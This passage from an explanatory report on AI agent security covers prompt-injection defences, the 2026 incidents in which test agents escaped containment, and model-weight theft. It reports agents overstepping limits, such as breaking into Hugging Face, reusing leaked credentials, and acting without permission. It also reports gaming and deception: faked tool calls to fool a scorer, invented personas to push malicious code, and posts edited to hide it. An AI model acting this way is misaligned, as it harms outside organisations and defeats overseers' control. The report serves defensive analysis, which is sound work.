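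| Claude Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, no safeguards | 3.7% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, with "auto mode" | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios within 10 |

Models have clearly become harder to hijack, but the low success rates per attempt can understate the risk. In coding tests, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to hijack Opus 5 succeeded, yet an attacker with 200 tries succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. The tests were also less adaptive than those of Nasr and colleagues. The "competition attacks" were a fixed set of 1,130 that people had developed against various models, and the coding attacker had practised on earlier models. Anthropic argues that its tests still favour attackers, because real attackers don't know the target system and risk detection with each attempt.

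The browser result is the most encouraging. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past checks on both incoming content and outgoing calls. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but each scenario allowed only ten attempts. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, the result would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 2.3 percent of scenarios. These limits weaken The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers. Nasr and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks could beat several detectors in combination. The classifier may stay effective longer than the probes, because an attacker still needs the agent to do something harmful, however the text is worded.

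### Planning before reading

David C advises developers to concentrate on safeguards that restrict what the system can do without relying on a language model's judgement. One of the first such designs was CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It separates deciding what to do from reading untrusted text.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks a CaMeL version of the office agent to pay today's invoices. A first model receives her request and a description of the available tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program that opens each invoice, extracts the supplier's name and the amount, looks up the supplier's account in the firm's records, and pays. A second model reads the invoices and fills in the name and the amount. It has no tools, so if the fraudster's note misleads it, it can only return a wrong value.

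Ordinary software then runs the program and labels each value with its origin. Before every tool call, it checks those labels against the firm's rules, such as a requirement that account numbers come from the firm's own records. The fraudster can still lie about the amount, but he cannot add a step that e-mails him the list of unpaid invoices, because the first model finished the plan before anyone opened his invoice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that controls only which services a program can reach. If the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the program send private data in a plausible e-mail.

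The drawback of plan-first designs is that many useful tasks cannot be planned in advance. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to read a supplier's complaint and do whatever is needed to settle it, the right steps depend on what the complaint says. Nasr and colleagues did not attack plan-first designs because their attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios, but they caution that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them current. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove that no information leaks, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

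Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection by controlling how information flows through an agent. In systems of this kind, data keeps a label as the agent processes it, and fixed rules determine where data with that label may go.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

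To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads text he controls, has access to private data, and can send information out. The office agent could do all three once the firm let it answer suppliers. A simpler restriction is to remove any one of these abilities, which stops this kind of theft even if the model takes the fraudster's note for a genuine instruction.

Each choice removes something the firm wanted. An agent that cannot read strangers' mail cannot process invoices, and one without access to the accounts cannot tell a supplier when to expect payment. If the agent cannot send mail, it can still draft replies, but the bookkeeper has to check and send them. The firm could instead use two agents, one that reads invoices and fills in a form with fixed fields, and another that answers questions without seeing the invoices. This keeps most of the convenience for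 routine work, but the bookkeeper will have to handle unusual queries that need both. The restriction also does not prevent sabotage, because an injected instruction to delete files works without private data or an outgoing message.

David C repeats a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule covers sabotage as well as theft, because a stranger has no right to delete the firm's files. But a stranger also has no right to pay invoices from the firm's account, so an agent that obeyed the rule could read the mail and prepare payments, and something that had not read the mail would have to make them.

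### Asking a person

Human approval means that the agent proposes an action and waits until a person, such as a bookkeeper, permits it. The method suits agents whose steps nobody can plan in advance, and it needs no new technology, but how well it works depends on what the person sees.

An agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for approving it. In the Gray Swan competition, an attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user. In one scenario, the attacker used an injection to make an e-mail assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary. Among attacks that triggered the harmful action, about 53 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 also passed the check that the final answer hid it. Most products let users inspect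 a record of every tool call, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

The approval screen therefore has to show the action before it happens, with details from a source the attacker cannot edit. For a payment, it has to show the amount, the account number on file and the original order, and for an e-mail, the full text and the recipient's address. The bookkeeper can then notice that the agent is about to send a list of unpaid invoices outside the firm, even if the agent's explanation sounds reasonable.

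Checking 200 invoices at one minute each would take her three hours and twenty minutes, and she is unlikely to read the last as carefully as the first. The firm could ask her to approve only payments over 500 euros and e-mails with attachments. If ten items a day met those conditions, she would need ten minutes, but a fraudster who guessed the payment limit could stay just below it. Anything that needs her approval also has to wait until she comes in, so the agent can finish less of its work overnight.

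## Agents that act: permissions, containment and the incidents of 2026

The office agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to fool it, as when it split a large invoice into small payments to stay under its limit. Suppose it instead searches the shared drive, finds a file where the director saved his banking password, logs in as him and pays the invoice in full. The invoice is genuine, but nobody gave the agent permission to use that account.

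An agent causes this kind of harm only when it has a goal, meets an obstacle, can reach a credential or network connection, and keeps looking for another way after the obvious one fails. The payment would not have happened if any one of these had been missing. A less persistent agent, for instance, would have told the bookkeeper that the invoice was over its limit.

Developers train agents to be persistent because complex tasks require it, but the same training can reward an agent for going too far. OpenAI reports that in one of its training runs, an agent had to make a social-media post show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and earned its reward. Training reinforces rewarded behavior, so the agent becomes more likely to try something similar the next time it is stuck.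 OpenAI found that this sort of probing increased during one run.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put through security tests sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

### Limits around an agent

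Before setting technical limits, the firm has to tell the agent what its task includes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) asks outside testers to write these boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If an agent is told it has no internet access but then reaches the internet, it may conclude that what it finds there is part of an exercise. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, although it works only if the model obeys it.

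Containment means the technical limits that keep an agent within the systems it is allowed to use. One such limit is a separate identity. If the office agent has its own account instead of borrowing the bookkeeper's, the records show which of them did what, and the firm can lock out one without the other. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from leaks. If the director's password had expired on the day he saved it, the agent could not have used it. But expiry does not help if the agent obtains the key a system uses to issue new credentials.

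Outbound network limits block every connection that is not on an approved list. The office agent's list has to include the bank, the mail server and the accounting system, which have connections of their own. If the accounting system fetches files from the internet on request, the agent may be able to use it to reach sites that are not on the list.

Logging records what the agent did, and the log should be kept on a machine the agent cannot change. People who read the log only after damage has occurred can learn what caused it, but they are too late to prevent it. Live monitoring checks actions as they happen, or just before, and can block them or alert a person. That person needs a way to stop the run and a rule about when to use it. OpenAI has now adopted such a rule for serious alerts, under which the staff on call should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that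 the alert is false.

Several limits protect much better than one if they fail independently. If each of three layers misses one attempt in ten, and the misses are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same attempt is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same server, an agent that takes over the server can defeat them together.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

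In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems that serve users of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published their own findings the same day. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the models' written reasoning.

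The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, but could install software from an internal package server that fetched packages from outside. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

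This arrangement depended on the package server only delivering packages, which was no longer the case by May. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent that lacked a file for a training task left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began writing their own. They could do this without an exploit because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had seen some of this activity. On 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

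The agents continued until 4 July, when their traffic took down the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. In June, at least, it was mostly a failure to act, since the responders had correctly identified what was happening and let it continue. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered.

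On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board on the rebuilt server. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. It also had "recruiters" persuade agents that were low on computing budget to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but from which the others could learn.

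On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain some of the company's own credentials, then ran commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator access on several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

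Many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. No alarm at OpenAI ended the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

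OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, when other agents being tested took over part of its research systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

### What the agents were after

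Wijk and colleagues report that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, but they didn't simply submit it because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Their written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined it because they expected it to help the group's research, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". These findings contradict Fortune (2026), which wrote in July, before either report appeared, that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and that they did not know they were hacking.

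As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not make the check that the agents attacked a company to get around. An agent could have submitted the computed flag and received full marks. The agents also tried to falsify the record they thought the scorer would read. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain tool calls that agents faked, apparently all as small trials.

The impossible tasks were a real obstacle. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These make up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

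OpenAI still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. This description fits the agents' first requests on 8 July, which were for public material about the tests, but it doesn't explain why agents that already had the flags kept going. Wijk and colleagues' explanation accounts for this, but their evidence has weaknesses. They had six days at OpenAI and could not query the main model. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They worry that this made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

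The agreed period for the outside researchers' inquiry began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. A later article in Fortune (2026) wrongly states that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover the events of May or the agents' training, so the public depends on OpenAI's account of those.

### Other agents, other assumptions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which a model had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The table compares these cases with the two at OpenAI and one that AISI found in its own testing.

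| Date in 2026 | Agents | What they did | Assumption that failed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between April and July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a real company and reached several hundred rows of its data | The test had no internet access, and its target was fictional | Anthropic, in its review |
| Between April and July | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | The test had no internet access | The package registry's security systems removed the package; Anthropic found the cause in its review |
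| Between April and July | An internal Anthropic model | Broke into a real company's web application | The test had no internet access | Anthropic, in its review |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face | The package server would only deliver packages | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| 19 July | Another internal OpenAI model | Gained administrator access to OpenAI's research systems | Earlier agents had left nothing that later ones could use | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
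| 25–28 July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test by AISI | Acted against real people and projects online | Agents would use the internet only to download tools | AISI's security team |

Anthropic ran its tests with an outside company, Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and four of the six came from one scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. If such runs had been spread evenly, a tester who read 1,000 transcripts would have had a 96 percent chance of seeing none. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

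The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued each time, twice because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The internal model, the newest of the three, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic says this may be a sign of progress, but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend.

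### Tests by AISI and other outsiders

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, so the agents did not escape containment. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

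In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down all the runs within an hour.

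This comes to 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21 percent) and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). These rates are uncertain because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, in which later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but in others the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed.

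GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, behaved similarly in simulated tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security vendor Socket, draws on independent evaluations that OpenAI describes in the model's system card. Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, against the maintainers of open-source projects. It also created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without receiving it.

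OpenAI's own tests point the other way. In realistic browsing and office work, it found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take excessive access or circumvent controls. Both results can be right, because office work seldom gives a model a reason to attack anyone. How often a model completes an attack also depends on its ability as well as its inclination:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed.

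Suppose an older and a newer model each attempted an attack in 30 percent of runs (all numbers here are invented). If the older model succeeded in 20 percent of its attempts and the newer one in 90 percent, they would complete attacks in 6 and 27 percent of runs. The newer model would be no more likely to attempt an attack, but it would complete more than four times as many.

### Why a test environment needs production-grade security

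When customers use a model, the developer usually has filters in front of it and a prompt that sets limits, and may also have a second model that checks risky actions. Testers remove many of these safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. They often do so before release, when nobody yet knows how capable the model is, and they repeat the test thousands of times with tasks that reward persistence. The isolation of the test environment may then be the only thing keeping the model from reaching other people's computers. Anthropic concedes that in its incidents it had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of that environment.

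Anthropic now argues that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. Nothing inside a test environment is real, so an intruder would find little to steal, but an agent inside it could still harm people outside.

The limits described above should apply to tests as well as products. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their testing and training after the incidents. Anthropic asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. They should also check that each task has a solution and, before the real test, have the model try to break out of its sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI removed the package server from the affected research environment.

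These measures make some tests less informative. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is. AISI intends to keep internet access for tests that need it, but staff will have to justify it each time, and monitors will watch the run in real time.

### Were these ordinary misconfigurations?

A sceptic could argue that these incidents need no new explanation. Testers left an internet connection open, gave many agents the same login, set tasks that had no solution, and let a run continue after an alert. Security engineers have known about most of these mistakes for decades. In July, Anthropic similarly described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Some experimental evidence also supports this view. In preliminary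 experiments, OpenAI found that models taking ExploitGym could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and prompt of its commercial products.

The reply works best for Anthropic's cases, where the agents used an open connection and basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and had some reason to think they were in a simulation. It works less well for OpenAI's agents, which exploited previously unknown flaws and, after OpenAI rebuilt the server, found a new way out in only about two days. A misconfiguration explains why an agent had the opportunity, but not what it did next. A misconfigured spreadsheet program shows an error message and stops, whereas an agent may treat the error as one more obstacle to get around.

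Better settings would not have changed everything the agents did. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, and some of the agents in AISI's test broke the rules even when they had a legitimate way to finish. Anthropic had revised its view by the end of August, and now attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing it is in a simulation. The other is a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

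Anthropic also tested whether training could produce such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then put it into simulations based partly on the Hugging Face and AISI cases. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other simulated systems. The same model before this training did not go as far, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. Because the training was deliberately bad, the experiment shows a possible cause but not how much that cause contributed in July.

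OpenAI's own review supports this. It found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the Hugging Face attack, but nobody outside the company has checked that finding. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work, a process that could take weeks or months. The agreement under which Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI excluded both tasks.

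## Keeping the model from being copied

A developer's filters, logs and network limits apply only to copies of the model that the developer runs. If a developer withholds a model because it can find flaws in software such as the office agent's PDF library, and a criminal gang copies the weights, the gang can run the model on rented machines as if it were open-weight. The library's makers, who could use the model to find and fix those flaws, still have to wait for the public release.

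Running a stolen model costs little compared with making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of 78 million dollars for training GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

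### Ways to get the same ability

RAND lists 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, and warns that strong protection against one kind does not make up for a gap in another. An outside hacker might use a zero-day to enter the cluster where the model runs, or find a forgotten second copy on a poorly protected machine. An employee may already have permission to read the weights, and a foreign government can bribe or blackmail that employee, or get its own agent hired. Attackers can also get around the developer's defences through its suppliers, because the developer installs their software and lets some of them into its systems.

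Someone with an authorised account, or with another person's password, can use the model without holding its weights, but only until the developer closes the account. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the hosted model's answers. The rival keeps the new model's weights even after losing access to the original, and the new model imitates the original on the kinds of task the rival asked about.

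A rival can also find out how the developer trained its model, though it still has to pay for its own training run. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that nobody can lock such know-how in one place, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each level should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

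| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on staff devices, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
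| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

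Attackers have also become stronger since 2024. RAND requires four layers at SL4 partly because states hold large numbers of zero-days, but models such as Mythos Preview can now find zero-days too. Researchers who wrote the RAND study warn in an essay for IFP, an American think tank, that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A criminal gang with such a model might get through defences designed to stop the gangs of 2024.

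### Which levels developers have reached

Outsiders mostly have to guess which security levels developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that nobody has stated these levels publicly, and gave her own estimate. She also said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. RAND rules this out from SL2 upwards, so a developer that allows it falls short of SL2 on that point, however well it guards its data centres.

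No one appears to have reached SL5 yet. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for AI data centres, is only a first revision, and the IFP essay calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

The evidence about SL3 is indirect. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it was reducing the number of human and automated accounts that can reach model weights. RAND considers limiting the number of people with access critical to SL3. Anthropic evidently thought too many accounts had access, but the announcement doesn't prove that it was below SL3. In July, an internal model at OpenAI had gained administrator access to research systems. SL3 should stop a disgruntled employee, and an AI agent with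 that access resembles one.

### Slowing the copy down

A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so stealing them over a network requires an unusually large transfer. A developer can make that transfer slower by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, and

time to copy = bits to copy ÷ bits per second.

The last column covers the case where the thief first shrinks the model to a quarter of its size by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

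| Outgoing rate | One terabyte | Compressed to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about two hours, so a thief could finish in an evening after the staff have gone home. At 10 megabits per second, the copy takes about nine days, which gives the developer more time to notice the transfer and cut the connection. Stopping it halfway is usually enough, because a model with half its weights missing does not work.

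Compression can use up that margin. AISI's security team took three days to notice what its test agents were doing online in July. In that time, at 10 megabits per second, a thief could copy about a third of the full terabyte, or all of the compressed version with most of a day to spare.

A patient thief can also keep the transfer small enough to pass for normal traffic. At a tenth of the 10-megabit allowance, copying the full terabyte would take 93 days. A state may accept that delay, since RAND reports that most advanced, well-resourced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. But the developer may have a better model by the time the copy is complete.

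Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. How much a limit disrupts legitimate use depends a great deal on how many people use the model. If a million users each receive 1,000 words a day, or about 6 kilobytes, the service sends out an average of roughly 0.6 megabits per second. With 100 million users, it sends out 56 megabits per second, a rate at which a terabyte would leave in under two days. A limit therefore suits a model withheld from the public and used by a few dozen partner organisations much better than it suits a popular chatbot.

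RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, because an intruder who controls a machine can change its software settings. A hardware limit still doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, nor does it prevent distillation, which uses the answers that the developer wants to send out.

### Learning from the answers

To distil a hosted model, a rival writes many prompts about the skill it wants, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the hosted model grade answers from the model it is training, and use the grades as rewards. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

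In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of carrying out distillation attacks through fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Its post refers only to its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) described the accusation as one of breaking corporate law. Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that the company wrote to two US senators about a campaign by Alibaba's Qwen team, which it said ran from 22 April to 5 June.

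| Company accused | Accounts claimed | Exchanges claimed | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Part of about 24,000 | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million | Coding by agents |
| Alibaba | 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | Coding and other advanced abilities |

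All these numbers come from Anthropic. It says that technical details of the requests led it to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Its post describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies, including the National Security Agency, later made similar accusations in an advisory of 8 September. It adds that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

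If the Alibaba figures are right, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges in 45 days, or 26 a day, which a programmer could easily send. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on how often one set of credentials can query a model, but a limit low enough to catch these accounts would also block ordinary customers. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. Resellers make these patterns harder to detect by mixing distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Closing accounts one at a time achieves little because the reseller opens new ones.

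A large number of exchanges does not show how good the resulting model is. Anthropic argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it competes with these firms and supports limits on chip exports to China. Still, the claim fits how distillation works, since the student model learns from the teacher model's answers and can pick up an improvement only after the teacher has it. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Copying at that speed would shorten whatever lead a delay gives defenders.

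Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If the training data is mostly the original's answers about coding, it includes few refusals of dangerous requests, so the distilled model is unlikely to learn to refuse them.

Withholding a model protects it against this kind of copying as long as outsiders cannot query it. Kundu reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of wanting to bring Qwen closer to Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was not open to the public, so fake customer accounts would presumably have reached only Anthropic's weaker models.

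### Strangers with access to Mythos Preview

Unauthorized people can gain access to a withheld model even if its weights stay secure. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* relays a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private forum accessed Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. The group reportedly gained access through an outside vendor with poor access controls and did not use the model for hacking.

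Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and said it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. That fits Bloomberg's account, which placed the weak point at a vendor. Bloomberg described people using the model and did not suggest that they had copied its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access, much as the risk of a successful prompt injection grows with repeated attempts. If each of 50 partners had an independent 1 percent chance of giving an outsider access during a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 percent. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing fewer partners or requiring better security from them and their vendors, but this excludes some of the smaller organisations that most need help with their software.

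### Anthropic's repairs to its own systems

The August announcement also included blocking outgoing traffic by default on Anthropic's computing clusters, checking identities more strictly on internal services, and retiring old services. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced highly restricted computing clusters for training and running the company's most sensitive models. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its know-how as well as its weights. It postponed training its next model to do this work.

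Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) distinguishes these from the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects. In a passage quoted by Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Amodei calls the number representative of what AI is finding across the industry. Birchtree's blogger has seen higher numbers from other companies that used Mythos.

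The figure of 18,000 repairs is Anthropic's own count. A trivial flaw in a cafeteria booking system could add as much to it as a serious one on the path to the weights, and it does not show how many flaws remain. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said of persistent attackers that "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." The attack surface is everything an intruder can reach and try to break. On that view, the restricted clusters could matter more than the repairs, because they leave an intruder fewer places to look for flaws.

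Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write. This resembles RAND's SL5 rule that software should come from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. The change means attackers can no longer get in through some suppliers, but the new code has new flaws, and fewer outsiders will look for them. Anthropic will also depend more on Claude, so a hidden fault in Claude could end up in the systems that guard its successor.

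## How fast attack capability grows, and what attackers have done with it

How much a stolen model would help a criminal gang depends on how well models can break into networks. In tests, that ability is growing very fast. Records of real attacks show a smaller change, mostly in how quickly and cheaply attackers can exploit existing weaknesses.

### A break-in with 32 steps

AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network, much as the fraudster would after his crafted PDF ran commands on the bookkeeper's computer. It then has to complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

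In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before.

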